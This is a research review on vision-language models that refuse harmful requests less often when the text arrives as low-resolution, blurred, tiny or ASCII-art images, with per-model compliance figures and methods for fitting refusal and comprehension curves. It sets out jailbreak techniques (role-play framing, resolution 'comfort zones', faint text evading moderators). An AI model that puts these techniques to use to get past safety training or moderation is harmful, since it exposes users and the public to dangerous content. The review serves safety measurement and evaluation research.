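# Comprehension and refusal thresholds for degraded harmful inputs in multimodal models

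## How models read images, refuse requests and show thresholds

A vision-language model is a language model that takes images as well as text. Developers train these models to refuse some requests, such as requests for help making a weapon, and most models also refuse when the request appears as sharp text in an image. But Song, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Hard to Read, Easy to Jailbreak*, found that models refused less often at lowered resolutions where they could still transcribe most of the words. In human vision, too, one ability can fail while a related one survives, as in masking and crowding, which psychologists have studied for decades. Comparing the human cases with the models' requires some background on how an image enters a language model, where refusals come from, and what a threshold is.

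### From pixels to tokens

Before a language model processes typed text, a program called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, each usually a word or part of a word. A fixed table supplies a list of numbers for each token, called its embedding, and the model's layers process the sequence of embeddings. Typed text can contain misspellings, but it can't be blurred, because a typed word yields the same embeddings whatever the font on the user's screen.

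Models compute embeddings for images instead of looking them up in a table, as they do for text. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), on a family of open models from Alibaba, describes a common design. A vision encoder divides the image into small squares, called patches, and computes a list of numbers for each. A small network, the merger, then compresses every block of two by two patches into one image token, which is as long as a text embedding. In the related Qwen2.5-VL models, according to *A failure of Imagination* (2026), these image tokens go in the same sequence as the embeddings of typed words. One language model then processes both.

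Image tokens can be coarse. For an image 896 pixels square, Qwen3-VL uses patches 16 pixels wide, which makes 56 × 56 = 3,136 patches, and merges them four at a time into 784 tokens. *VTCBench* (2025) gives the 784 figure, and 1,024 tokens for Qwen2.5-VL, whose patches are slightly smaller. Google's Gemma 3 starts from 4,096 patches and averages them down to 256 tokens, as *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) explains. One token covers a square 32 pixels wide in Qwen3-VL and 56 pixels wide in Gemma 3. These squares aren't aligned with words, and in small type a single square can take in several letters from each of two or three lines.

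In Qwen3-VL, the number of tokens is proportional to the area of the image, so halving the width and height of a 784-token image reduces it to 196 tokens. Blurring the same image at full size removes detail but keeps all 784 tokens. Both manipulations lower clarity, meaning how legible the experimenter makes the input, but in such a model, changing the resolution also changes how many tokens the request occupies.

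### The same words by two routes

*Same Semantics, Different Paths* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares how models perform when the same content enters as typed text (the text path) or as an image (the image path). On a test of retrieval, reasoning and memory over long documents, one Qwen3-VL model scored 55.60 with typed text and 35.10 with images of the same text. On shorter documents, severe changes to font, colour and spacing lowered the image score from 39.59 to 29.90, although the words stayed the same. Liang and colleagues attribute these results to vision encoders learning mostly from natural images, and so capturing the appearance of text better than its meaning.

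The size of the loss varies widely between models. In *VISTA-Bench*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave more than 30 models the same questions as text and as images of that text. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview lost 1.6 points on the image version and GPT-5.2 lost 11.7, though newer models have since replaced both.

Misread words explain at most part of the accuracy that models lose when they read text as images. In *When Does Optical Context Compression Pay Off?*, Ge (2026) had a Qwen model transcribe rendered articles, and it recovered 98.7% of the words. Its accuracy on questions about those articles still fell from 92.65% with typed text to 88.22% with images, and its output, mostly reasoning, more than doubled in length. Another model, Kimi-K3, scored 94.79% with the original text and 92.41% with images. When Ge gave Kimi-K3 its own transcription of the images as typed text, its accuracy rose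 to 94.66%, so the words were recoverable from the images.

*Reading, Not Thinking* (Sun, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports almost the opposite symptom. On arithmetic word problems, one model's responses averaged 617 characters for typed questions and 32 for questions rendered as images. Sun and colleagues attribute most of the lost accuracy to this skipped reasoning rather than to misreading. Ge suggests that the two findings may differ because some models reason at length before answering and others do not, which is plausible but untested. The studies agree that a model can read the words in an image and still handle them differently from typed words. None of these tests involved harmful requests, so this difference is not limited to requests a model might refuse.

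### Refusal as a trained response

After its initial training on a very large body of text, a language model continues whatever text it receives. Developers then train it to refuse some requests. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI does this. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on requests paired with good responses. In reinforcement learning, the model writes responses, a grader scores them, and training makes responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. Under the older version of this scheme, the model learned a boundary between requests to comply with and requests to refuse.

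A boundary learned from examples can follow the wording of a request more closely than its substance. Yuan and colleagues give a case in which OpenAI's o3 model refused a request and then fully answered another that asked for the same information in more neutral terms. For GPT-5 the company changed what it rewards. A grader gives each response a score for safety, *s*, and one for helpfulness, *h*, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is their product:

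*r* = *h* × *s*

An unsafe answer gets no credit, however helpful it is, while a general answer that leaves out the dangerous detail can get substantial credit. This makes refusals harder to count, because some responses are now partial, safe answers that are neither outright refusals nor harmful compliance (answering the harmful request). Anyone who sorts responses into two categories has to decide where to put these partial answers.

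Much of this training uses typed text, so it may not carry over to requests that arrive as images. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, using 472 harmful requests on ten open models. The models refused between 79% and nearly 100% of the requests when typed. When the harmful words appeared as clear text in an image, next to a neutral typed question, the models refused 62% to 100%, and in seven of the ten models the two rates differed by five points or less. When the image was a picture of harmful content, with the same neutral question, they refused 10% to 93%. Refusal in these models seems to depend much more on words than on depicted scenes, and it mostly persists when the words are shown clearly in an image instead of typed.

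*Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (2026) reports experiments that take a pattern of internal activity associated with refusing typed requests and add it while the model processes an image. The model then refused more unsafe inputs, but also more safe ones. Image processing is evidently connected to what the model learned about refusing text. Any explanation of why models refuse blurred requests less often must account for why this connection works less well when text is hard to read but still legible than when it is sharp.

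### Long documents as compact images

Giving a model low-resolution text can save computation, so people may do it for ordinary reasons as well as for attacks. In a standard language model, each token interacts with every other, so doubling the length of a document roughly quadruples that part of the computation. An image token can carry more text than a text token, so rendering a long document as pictures of its pages shortens the sequence.

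In *DeepSeek-OCR*, Wei, Sun and Li (2025) tested how far text can be compressed by rendering it as an image. Their encoder turns a 1,024 × 1,024-pixel page image into 4,096 patches and then into 256 tokens. When a page held up to ten times as many text tokens as image tokens, the model reproduced the text with 97% precision; at twenty times, precision was about 60%. *Glyph* (2025) applies the same approach to novel-length inputs, using *Jane Eyre* (about 240,000 text tokens) as its example. In Liang and colleagues' setup, rendering text as images reduced the average input from 20,673 tokens to 8,145 and roughly doubled processing speed.

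Smaller type brings larger savings, so the method encourages text that is close to illegible. How small the type can be depends on the model and the task. Ge found that text could be compressed only 1.13 to 1.97 times if general-purpose models were to stay within a few points of their accuracy on typed text. At 2.41 times, one Qwen model lost 11.8 points. These research results do not establish how many commercial products feed text to models this way, but they do mean that models may receive small, coarse text in normal use. Song and colleagues therefore treat the loss of refusals as a risk of compression and not only as a trick.

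### What a threshold is

The idea of a threshold is easiest to see in human reading. What is the smallest print a person can read? Vision scientists state print size as the angle the letters take up at the eye, since a letter twice as far away casts an image half as large on the retina. Legge and Bigelow (2011), in *Does print size matter for reading?*, give the conversion:

angle in degrees ≈ 57.3 × height of the letter ÷ viewing distance

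A lowercase "x" in a newspaper, 1.4 mm tall and 40 cm from the eye, spans 0.2 degrees, or 12 minutes of arc (sixtieths of a degree). The threshold size for English letters averaged about half that for the 30 participants in *Visual requirement for Chinese reading with normal vision*, at 6.1 minutes of arc, or about 0.7 mm at the same distance.

Letters become illegible gradually as they shrink, so a threshold like 6.1 does not mean that every letter above it is legible and none below it is. A researcher can measure this change by showing someone single letters in many sizes, many times each, and asking for a guess whenever the person is unsure. Plotting the share of correct answers against letter size gives an S-shaped curve. At the smallest sizes the letters are specks, and guessing among 26 of them gives about 4% correct. As size increases, the share rises slowly at first, then steeply,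 and levels off where nearly every answer is correct.

Psychologists call such a curve a psychometric function. It gives the probability of a response at each level of a stimulus. The threshold is the size at which the curve reaches a chosen height, often halfway between floor and ceiling. Here that would be about 52% correct, so the person still gets almost half the letters wrong at threshold. Choosing 80% instead would give a larger threshold from the same answers.

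Sun and colleagues shrank images of school science questions and found that most models stayed accurate down to half the original resolution, below which their accuracy fell steeply. For harmful requests, one can plot two curves against image clarity. The comprehension curve shows the share of requests the model correctly understands at each level, and the refusal curve shows the share of harmful requests it refuses. Each curve has its own threshold, and the gap is the distance between the two thresholds along the clarity axis. If the refusal threshold is at a higher clarity than the comprehension threshold, the model understands most requests between them but refuses comparatively few.

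People also have two thresholds for reading. Reading acuity is the smallest print a person correctly recognises, and critical print size is the smallest they can read at full speed. *Joint effects of visual acuity impairment and visual field loss* measures both with a chart of sentences in progressively smaller type. For one typeface in *Assessment of newly designed fonts for visual accessibility*, average reading acuity was −0.25 and average critical print size was −0.03 on a logarithmic scale, so print had to be about 1.7 times larger for full-speed reading than for reading at all. Fast reading may just need more of the same visual signal, so the two thresholds don't require two mechanisms, and the same caution applies to a model with two thresholds.

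### Masking, crowding and the main question

Masking makes a target harder to see by showing another pattern over it, next to it, or just before or after it. For example, viewers may be unable to identify a word that appears briefly and is immediately followed by a jumble of letter fragments.

Crowding is the failure to identify a visible target because other items are too near it. A letter seen in peripheral vision may be easy to name on its own. When other items are close on either side, the viewer can see that something is there but cannot tell which letter it is.

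People sometimes respond in measurable ways to a masked word they cannot report, and they detect a crowded letter they cannot name. A researcher might compare these cases to a model that reads a request and does not refuse it, because each involves two responses to one stimulus, one of which persists after the other has failed. Psychologists have argued at length over what such patterns prove, and in particular over how to tell whether two processes are separate or one test is just harder than the other. Anyone comparing a comprehension curve with a refusal curve faces the same problem.

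The comparison with masking and crowding has clear limits. In masking, people cannot report a stimulus but still respond to it in some less deliberate way, whereas the model can report the words by transcribing them but fails to refuse. A blurred request also has no mask and, in any obvious sense, no crowding neighbours, unless packing several letters into one image token counts as something similar. The main question is whether research on masking and crowding helps explain why a model refuses a harmful request less often while it can still read it, or only offers a better way to measure the gap between reading and refusal.

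## Readable requests that models stop refusing

Song and colleagues provide most of the evidence that models can read a request and still refuse it less often. They placed each of 770 harmful requests from three public test sets inside a role-play scenario, a common way of weakening refusals. They rendered the text as images at nine resolutions, from 15 to 300 dots per inch (DPI), and gave the images to ten models with a short typed instruction to answer what the image asked. In separate runs, the models transcribed the images, and the researchers counted the characters and words each model got right.

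Three other language models judged whether each response was harmful. They agreed on 95.9% of the responses, and human experts decided the rest. The researchers reread 200 of the unanimous cases and found no errors, so the true error rate among them is probably below about 1.5%.

The judging is careful, but it measures harmful compliance, not refusal. A response that isn't harmful could be a refusal, a safe partial answer or a reply from a model that couldn't read the image, and the study doesn't count these separately. Its data therefore give only an upper limit on refusals. A model that complied with 40% of the requests refused at most 60%, and may have refused far fewer. For the same reason, a rise and fall in compliance doesn't by itself show at which levels of degradation models refuse.

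### Three ranges of resolution

Claude Sonnet 4.5 shows the pattern most clearly. It complied with none of the typed requests. When the requests were shown as images at 15 DPI, it transcribed nothing and complied with none. At 30 DPI, it transcribed 53.6% of the characters correctly and complied with 0.3% of the requests. At 60 DPI, those figures rose to 92.0% and 42.9%. Compliance then fell to 11.4% at 120 DPI and 0.1% at 150 DPI, where the transcriptions were more than 99% accurate.

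Song and colleagues divide the resolutions into three ranges. Up to 30 DPI, they write, the models can't read the text and so can't comply. From 45 to about 150 DPI, which they call the "attack comfort zone", the models read most of the text and comply more often. At 200 DPI and above, the models read almost everything and comply less.

The two Claude models fit this description well, and several others fit it only in part. At 30 DPI, where the text is supposedly unreadable, six of the ten models complied with between 25% and 81% of the requests. At 300 DPI, six models complied with between 35% and 90%, so only the other four fit the description of refusing sharp images. The table gives each model's harmful compliance for typed requests, for the sharpest images and at its peak, along with the share of characters it transcribed correctly at that peak. All figures are percentages from the study's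 detailed results.

| Model | Typed | Image at 300 DPI | Peak | Characters right at peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 42.9 | 92.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 40.8 | 94.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 12.7 | 2.1 | 32.5 | 84.9 |
| Doubao Seed 1.6 | 17.3 | 4.7 | 47.1 | 77.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 31.4 | 35.1 | 67.4 | 92.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 35.3 | 44.5 | 70.3 | 91.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 36.7 | 46.4 | 86.2 | 96.0 |
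| GLM-4.5V | 29.2 | 58.3 | 66.7 | 97.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 47.5 | 48.1 | 57.5 | 99.5 |
| Intern-S1 | 90.8 | 90.0 | 95.0 | 99.7 |

In seven models, peak compliance was more than 25 percentage points higher than compliance with the sharpest images. With 770 requests, sampling error on any one rate is at most about 3.5 points either way, so chance can't explain rises of that size. Intern-S1, an open model built for scientific work, barely changed. It already complied with nine in ten typed requests, so its compliance had little room to rise.

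The paper's summary compares each model's peak compliance with its compliance on typed text, which is misleading for some models. GLM-4.5V's compliance rose from 29.2% with typed requests to 66.7% at its peak, but it was already 58.3% with sharp images. Most of the increase came from moving the request into an image, and lower resolution added only about eight points. For GPT-4.1, Doubao and Claude Haiku 4.5, compliance was lower with sharp images than with typed text, so the comparison with typed text understates the effect of low resolution.

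Other work on sharp images also finds that the effect of using an image varies. *Same Semantics, Different Outcome* (2026) moved whole harmful instructions from typed text into images, and compliance rose by 11.6 points on average across three models. *Safe in Its Own Words* (2026) tested five added safety instructions, including one to treat text in an image exactly as if the user had typed it, on two reasoning models that received harmful requests as images. Even with the best instruction for each model, R1-OneVision complied with 22.9% of the requests and LLaVA-CoT with 25.2%. Some models refuse less often when a request is presented as a sharp image instead of typed text, so isolating the effect of clarity requires comparing sharp images with degraded ones.

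### How much the models had read

The transcription scores at the peak look high, but they measure how much of a request a model could read when told to transcribe the image word for word. A model told to answer the request may read the image less thoroughly.

The scores are also averages over all the text in the image, much of which is the role-play scenario. The scenarios follow a template, so their wording is easier to guess than the request's. A model could therefore score 90% even if it transcribed the scenario well but the request badly.

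The models probably guessed some of the text. Song and colleagues ran PaddleOCR, a conventional text-recognition program, on the images from the middle range, and it got 67.7% of the characters and 65.9% of the words right. They take this as a sign that the text was still objectively legible. But PaddleOCR missed about a third of the text that most of the models transcribed, and the models may have filled in some of the difference from context. *Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?* (2026) found that DeepSeek-OCR relied heavily on context. Its accuracy fell from about 90% to about 20% when the researchers scrambled the text so that context no longer helped. The fewer image tokens the model had for a page, the more it relied on guessing.

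At least for the purpose of refusing, a model that correctly infers a blurred word from its neighbours has understood it. A harmful answer is also some evidence that the model understood the request, because it is hard to give usable help with something one hasn't read. But the judges' criteria don't require a harmful response to match the original request, and they count even a merely willing reply to a harmful request as harmful. A model that caught only the gist of the scenario and improvised could therefore count as complying.

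As the resolution rose from 60 to 150 DPI, the share of words Claude Sonnet 4.5 got wrong fell from 10.8% to 0.9%, and its compliance fell from 42.9% to 0.1%. If its errors were mainly in the words that made a request harmful, it may have read enough to answer without recognising the harm. Doubao's results are even weaker evidence of a gap between being able to read a request and refusing it, since Doubao got three words in ten wrong when its compliance peaked.

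Of the ten models, Qwen3-VL-32B gives the strongest reason to think that some refusals disappear while the request remains readable. Between 300 and 120 DPI, the share of words it transcribed correctly fell from 99.7% to 98.2%, while the share of requests it complied with rose from 46.4% to 80.9%. The 1.5-point drop in word accuracy can hardly account for the 34.5-point rise in compliance, unless nearly all the misread words were the decisive ones.

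A smaller problem is that the transcription scores in the paper's summary table match the detailed results for only three of the ten models. For Qwen3-VL-235B, the table pairs compliance at 45 DPI with transcription accuracy at 90 DPI, so it lists character accuracy as 96.5% instead of 92.4%. For Intern-S1, it understates accuracy, giving 91.1% where the detailed results give 99.7%. The rise in compliance remains despite these mismatches, but they affect any estimate of how readable the text was when compliance peaked.

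### The part played by the role-play scenario

Song and colleagues repeated the test on two models using bare requests without the role-play, and low resolution raised compliance much less. Doubao's compliance went from 3.5% with sharp images to 9.2% with low-resolution ones, and Qwen3-VL's went from 3.1% to 11.7%. With the role-play, Doubao's had gone from 5.2% to 47.1% and Qwen3-VL's from 35.1% to 67.4%. (Doubao's sharp-image rate is 4.7% in the detailed results, another small mismatch.) Neither model complied with any bare request that was typed.

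Song and colleagues conclude that the role-play amplifies a weakness that exists without it. For Qwen3-VL, this depends on how the change is measured. In percentage points, low resolution raised its compliance rate nearly four times as much with role-play as without. But a model that starts near zero has to change a great deal before its rate moves many points, and odds (the number of requests complied with for each one not complied with) allow for this. Low resolution multiplied Qwen3-VL's odds of complying by about four in both conditions, so on this measure the role-play raised the starting level and left the effect of low resolution about the same. Low resolution multiplied Doubao's odds by about three for bare requests and by about sixteen with role-play, so in that model the two did reinforce each other.

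The image contained both the scenario and the request, so both became harder to read. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of blurring a harmful request on its own from the effect of blurring one that comes with an excuse. Rendering only the request or only the scenario at low resolution, and keeping the other sharp, would separate them.

The text around a request can greatly change how often models refuse it, even when everything is legible. Li and colleagues studied ten open models and found that clear harmful text in an image drew refusals between 10% and 60% of the time when the typed question beside it was benign, much less often than when the question was neutral. Song and colleagues used the same typed instruction at every resolution, so it can't explain the rise, but it may have affected how high the rates went.

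The paper doesn't explain how the researchers narrowed the 994 requests left after removing duplicates to the final 770, which it calls "high-quality". If they favoured requests that suited the role-play, the selection would raise compliance at every resolution, and possibly more at some than at others.

### Blur, noise and Chinese text

Besides low resolution, Song and colleagues tested Doubao and Qwen3-VL with blur, noise, geometric distortion, interfering lines, coarse pixel blocks and partial covering. The paper reports that all six raised compliance above the baselines of 3.5% for Doubao and 8.1% for Qwen3-VL. Blur had by far the largest effect, raising compliance to 46.9% for Doubao, a relative increase of 1,240%, and to 64.9% for Qwen3-VL. The other five raised it to between 9.5% and 13.8% for Doubao and between 11.8% and 17.8% for Qwen3-VL.

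Doubao's 3.5% baseline equals its compliance rate for bare requests in sharp images. Qwen3-VL's 8.1% baseline matches neither of its sharp-image rates, which were 3.1% for bare requests and 35.1% with role-play, and the paper doesn't explain where it comes from. The choice of baseline greatly affects the result. If the blurred images included the role-play, Qwen3-VL's compliance rose from 35.1% to 64.9%, which is less than double and far below the reported eightfold increase. If the images with the other five kinds of damage, such as noise and distortion, also included it, that damage lowered Qwen3-VL's compliance to about half its sharp-image rate or less.

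The researchers applied each kind of damage at several strengths, but the paper reports only one rate per kind and no transcription accuracy. A low rate under heavy noise could therefore mean that the model refused or that it couldn't read the request. The blur result agrees with the resolution result. Blurring doesn't change the number of image tokens, so this suggests that the effect doesn't depend on having fewer tokens. The results for the other five kinds of damage provide little evidence either way.

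Compliance with Chinese requests also rose from the sharpest images to the middle range, by 53.6 percentage points in Doubao (from 16.7%), 26.7 in Qwen3-VL (from 18.3%) and 21.0 in GPT-4.1 (from 18.0%). The paper gives no transcription scores here either, so these figures extend the compliance finding to a second script but don't show whether the models could read the text.

Song and colleagues attribute their results to overload, meaning that deciphering the text leaves the model too little capacity to judge it. The curves alone don't favour this explanation over others, such as that the model recognises harm only when it reads every important word.

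### Studies in which compliance falls with legibility

Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg (2026) found a different curve with a larger set of requests. In *Reading Between the Pixels*, they rendered 1,000 harmful prompts at twelve type sizes and gave them to four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5. Compliance was lowest at the smallest size, rose steeply as the type grew, and then levelled off. Mistral Large 3 complied with 15.0% of requests at the smallest size and between 73% and 76% from the third-smallest size upwards. GPT-4o started at 0.3% and never exceeded 7.7%. Only Claude's curve resembled a hump, with a peak of 21.6% at the third-smallest size and rates between 16% and 19% at all larger sizes.

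A hump of three to five points is close to what chance would produce with 1,000 prompts, especially when one picks the highest of twelve rates. Blur produced no hump. Moderate blur left compliance the same or slightly lower in all four models, and heavy blur cut it sharply, from 18.0% to 0.7% in Claude.

The same version of Claude therefore showed a rise of 43 points in one study and almost none in the other. Type size doesn't explain the difference, because letter heights in pixels overlapped between the two studies. The prompts are a likelier reason. Those in *Reading Between the Pixels* already included techniques for defeating refusals, and Claude complied with 46.6% of them when they were typed, compared with none of the typed requests in Song and colleagues' set. When the prompts were shown as images, its compliance fell by more than half. Balakrishnan and colleagues also defined compliance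 more leniently, counting any useful information even if it came with warnings.

These experiments didn't measure transcription, so we can't tell where on their curves the models could read the text. The results don't refute the earlier finding, but they do show that harmful compliance doesn't generally peak at intermediate clarity. Whether it does seems to depend on the model and the prompts.

A follow-up shows that low compliance with small text shouldn't be counted as refusal, because the model may be unable to read the request. In *One Perturbation, Two Failure Modes*, Balakrishnan and Mendapara (2026) sorted GPT-4o's replies to 50 requests that it hadn't complied with in the smallest type. It said it couldn't read the text in 35 cases and refused in only 10. The researchers had chosen these 50 because GPT-4o and Claude complied with them when typed and not when degraded, so the proportions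 don't carry over to harmful requests in general.

Reading failures also dominate when models moderate content, deciding whether an image is safe to publish. In *Making MLLMs Blind*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and four Qwen3-VL models on harmful text that people could read. The models passed 80% to 98% of the images with tiny text as safe, and extracted the text in 18% to 40% of cases. With faint text, they passed 95% to 99.5% of the images and extracted the text in 3% to 9% of cases.

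Unlike Song and colleagues, these researchers had each model transcribe and judge the image in the same response, so both measurements come from a single reading. GPT-5 extracted 18.2% of the tiny texts and passed 98.0% of the images, so it must have done both in at least 16.2% of cases. In those cases, it seems to have read the text without recognising the harm. However, the extraction measure is loose, because it only checks that all the harmful text's characters appear in the response, and a moderator's verdict isn't the same as a refusal.

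Small differences in how researchers prepare images can also matter as much as the property they mean to study. In *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?*, Chen, Dawoud and colleagues (2026) tested whether dividing an image into more panels raises harmful compliance. In their early series, adding panels also changed how visible the request was. When they held visibility fixed, they found no detectable effect of the number of panels. In one model, a difference in padding and borders alone was associated with a 19-point gap. Song and colleagues used a single rendering procedure, so a replication with another layout would show how much of the rise is due to clarity.

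### When higher resolution hides the harmful word

In *Resolution Thresholds in VLM Detection of Harmful ASCII Art*, Hua and West (2026) studied a case where raising the resolution makes harmful text harder to read, whereas it made the text easier to read in every study discussed so far. They tested eight models on offensive words drawn as ASCII art, in which large letter shapes are filled with small typed characters. They used 20 English and 20 Chinese words, eight kinds of filling and ten resolutions.

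Detection tended to fall as resolution rose. Of the 62 testable combinations of model and filling, 37 showed a statistically significant decline, and none showed a significant increase. At high resolution the small characters are legible, and the models apparently read them and miss the large word they form. Shrinking the image merges the small characters into solid strokes, which makes the large word readable.

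The effect of the filling supports this account. When the filling was harmless Chinese words, two models built in China detected 69% of the offensive words at the smallest scale and none at the three largest. The other six models detected 36% at the smallest scale and 11% to 13% at the three largest. Hua and West suggest that models better at reading Chinese are more distracted by it once it becomes legible, but they note that two models are too few to test the idea.

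These results don't contradict those of Song and colleagues, because raising the resolution here makes the filling clearer but the word that carries the harm harder to find. Anyone who plots refusals against resolution should first establish which text higher resolution makes legible.

The scoring limits what the study can show about refusal. Hua and West asked the models for the dominant emotion of each image and counted "negative" as detection. They didn't ask the models to answer or refuse anything. In one example, Gemini 3 Flash correctly read a disguised swear word but labelled the image neutral because it contained only plain text. This counted as a failure to detect. Hua and West regard such cases as rare exceptions.

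They also fitted a curve to each combination to estimate the resolution at which detection passes 50%. Some of these estimates are meaningless. For Grok 4.1 Fast with one filling, the fitted threshold was −6.4 on a scale that runs from 0.1 to 1, with a margin of error from −56 to 43. The model's detection rate hardly changed with resolution, so the fit could not locate a 50% point.

### Speech and newer models

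If hard-to-read input in general makes models stop refusing, muffled or noisy speech should do the same. The evidence on speech so far mostly concerns requests that are easy to hear. *VoxSafeBench* (2026), a test for models that accept audio, found that refusal rates for explicitly harmful requests stay high when the requests are spoken instead of typed, and rise for Gemini models. *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* (2026) reports "comprehension-aware" refusal rates for two speech models, Qwen2 and Phi4, and finds that Phi4 generally refuses more. A comprehension-aware rate suits a study of degraded speech, but these results don't show how refusals change as speech becomes harder to understand.

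*VoxSafeBench* reports a gap between perceiving and acting in a privacy test. GPT-4o-Audio detected background speech in 57.5% of cases but adjusted its response to it in only 8.3%. Gemini 3 Pro detected it in 91.5% and adjusted in 94.3%. A model can evidently detect something relevant to safety and fail to act on it, though another model given the same recordings may not have this problem.

Because models differ this much, it is risky to apply Song and colleagues' rates to current systems. All ten models they tested date from 2025, and there seems to be no published replication on models from late 2026. Newer models may well read small text better and so understand requests at lower clarity. If they didn't also refuse at lower clarity, the gap between comprehension and refusal would widen.

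## Measuring the comprehension curve and the refusal curve

To measure the gap between the comprehension and refusal thresholds, a researcher needs to fit a comprehension curve and a refusal curve to responses to the same requests, because neither harmful compliance nor transcription accuracy gives a refusal threshold. Vision scientists have worked out how to fit such curves to people's responses, and most of their methods carry over to models. But they assume that an observer gets almost everything right once the stimulus is clear, which doesn't hold for models.

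### Four numbers for one curve

Wichmann and Hill, in *The psychometric function I*, write the curve as

*P*(*x*) = *γ* + (1 − *γ* − *λ*) × *F*(*x*)

Here *x* is clarity, *P*(*x*) is the probability of the response, and *F* is an S-shaped function that climbs from 0 to 1. A common choice for *F* is the logistic function, in which exp means e (about 2.718) raised to a power:

*F*(*x*) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−*k*(*x* − *m*)))

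The threshold, *m*, is the clarity at which *F* equals one half, and changing it slides the curve left or right. The slope, *k*, sets how steeply the curve climbs. If *x* is the base-2 logarithm of the resolution, one unit of *x* is a doubling of resolution, or one octave. With a slope of 4 per octave, *F* is 12% half an octave below the threshold and 88% half an octave above it. *F* climbs from 5% to 95% over about one and a half octaves, a factor of 2.8 in resolution.

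The guess rate, *γ*, is the floor of the curve. In *Repeatability of Foveal Sensitivity Measured Using Adaptive Optics Microperimetry*, where people report whether they see a light, it is how often they report one at zero intensity. For a four-way multiple-choice test of comprehension, it would be 25%. For refusal, it is how often the model refuses an image with nothing legible in it, which may be above zero because a cautious model might refuse any image it can't make out.

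The lapse rate, *λ*, is the distance from the ceiling of the curve to 100%. In people it reflects blinks and slips of attention, and Wichmann and Hill advise encouraging or replacing any observer whose true rate exceeds 6%. The rate can be far larger for refusal curves. In Song and colleagues' experiment, Qwen3-VL-32B complied with 46% of the sharpest role-play images, so its refusal curve can't rise above 54%. Many of these "lapses" are probably requests the model would answer at any clarity rather than random slips, so the lapse rate for refusal is worth reporting as a separate result.

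A low ceiling also changes where the threshold appears to be. For example, a refusal curve with a slope of 4, a threshold of 80 DPI and a ceiling of 60% reaches its halfway point, 30% refusal, at 80 DPI. Someone who defined the threshold as 50% refusal would put it at about 106 DPI and overstate the gap by 0.4 octaves. If the ceiling were below 50%, the curve would never reach 50% refusal, and that definition would give no threshold.

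Both ends of the curve therefore need their own data. *How many neurons are sufficient for perception of cortical activity?* describes a detection experiment in which the subject responds by licking. It takes the guess rate from catch trials with no stimulus and the lapse rate from the highest response rate to any stimulus. For a model, blank or fully illegible images can serve as catch trials. The upper end is harder to establish. *Lapses in perceptual decisions reflect exploration* counts only errors at the true plateau as lapses, because errors on the easiest stimulus may mean it wasn't easy enough. For models, this means adding clearer images until the refusal rate stops changing.

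### Fitting the curve and its uncertainty

Suppose a model refuses *r* of *n* requests at each clarity level. For any values of the four parameters, one can calculate how probable those counts would be. Maximum-likelihood fitting searches for the values that make them most probable, by maximising this quantity summed over the levels:

*r* × log *P*(*x*) + (*n* − *r*) × log(1 − *P*(*x*))

The sum is very sensitive to errors where the curve predicts near-certain success. Wichmann and Hill illustrate this with an observer who completed six blocks of about 50 trials and made a single slip on the last trial of the easiest block. The slip cut the fitted slope from 1.045 to 0.560 when they fixed the lapse rate at zero, but only changed it to 1.062 when they let the lapse rate vary.

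In their simulations, fixing the lapse rate at zero also biased the thresholds. More data made the estimates more precise but did not reduce the bias, so a researcher would be more likely to find a difference between two conditions where none existed. The same error could create a gap between the comprehension and refusal thresholds. Refusal curves can have much lower ceilings than comprehension curves, so setting both ceilings to 100% would distort the two thresholds by different amounts.

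Standard software needs adjusting for the same reason. *Psignifit*, the University of Tübingen's free toolbox for fitting these curves, uses Bayesian methods, which combine the data with prior assumptions about each parameter. *Painfree and accurate Bayesian estimation of psychometric functions for (potentially) overdispersed data* (Schütt, Harmeling and colleagues, 2016) gives the default assumption about the lapse rate, which has an average of 9% and less than a 1% chance of exceeding 40%. This assumption suits trained human observers but would pull the fitted ceiling of a model like Qwen3-VL-32B too high.

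Wichmann and Hill simulated a task with a known guess rate of 50%. They found that 120 trials per curve were too few for some choices of stimulus levels, and that 480 were enough to remove the bias when the lapse rate was free to vary. A refusal curve probably needs more, because both its floor and its ceiling are unknown.

A fitted threshold means little without an interval around it. Wichmann and Hill, in *The psychometric function II*, use a bootstrap, which simulates many new data sets from the fitted curve and refits each one. The spread of the refitted thresholds gives the interval. Schütt and colleagues note that such intervals come out too narrow when responses vary more than independent coin tosses would, as they do when a person tires or loses attention. Their model multiplies the variance at each level by

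1 + (*N* − 1) × *η*²

where *N* is the number of trials in a block and *η* runs from 0 to 1. With a moderate *η* of 0.2, the variance for blocks of 25 trials nearly doubles.

A model's responses aren't independent, because ten responses to one request resemble each other more than responses to ten different requests. Suresh, Dayal and colleagues (2026) had the same problem in *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient*, with 900 questions about only 176 images. They resampled the images 10,000 times, keeping all the questions about each image together. The equivalent here is to resample requests, keeping each request's responses at every clarity level and on both measures together, then refit both curves and record the gap. Repeating this gives a set of gaps, and the middle 95% of them is an interval for the gap itself, which is more useful than checking whether two separate intervals overlap.

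### Three grades of comprehension

The easiest way to test whether a model understands a request is to have it transcribe the request. Song and colleagues compute accuracy as one minus the fraction of characters or words that are mismatched. This score counts every word equally, although a single word may be what makes the request harmful. If a model reads "bomb" as "tomb" in a request of 20 words and 100 letters, it scores 95% for words and 99% for letters, even though the request it has read is harmless.

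Average word accuracy can overstate how well a model reads the words that determine a request's meaning. The gap is larger when those words are rare, because context helps less with them than with "the" or "how". Suppose a request has 18 common words, each of which the model reads correctly 98% of the time, and two decisive words, each of which it reads correctly 70% of the time. Its average word accuracy is about 95%, but if errors on the two decisive words are independent, it gets both right only 49% of the time. Researchers can avoid this problem by marking the decisive words in advance and scoring them separately.

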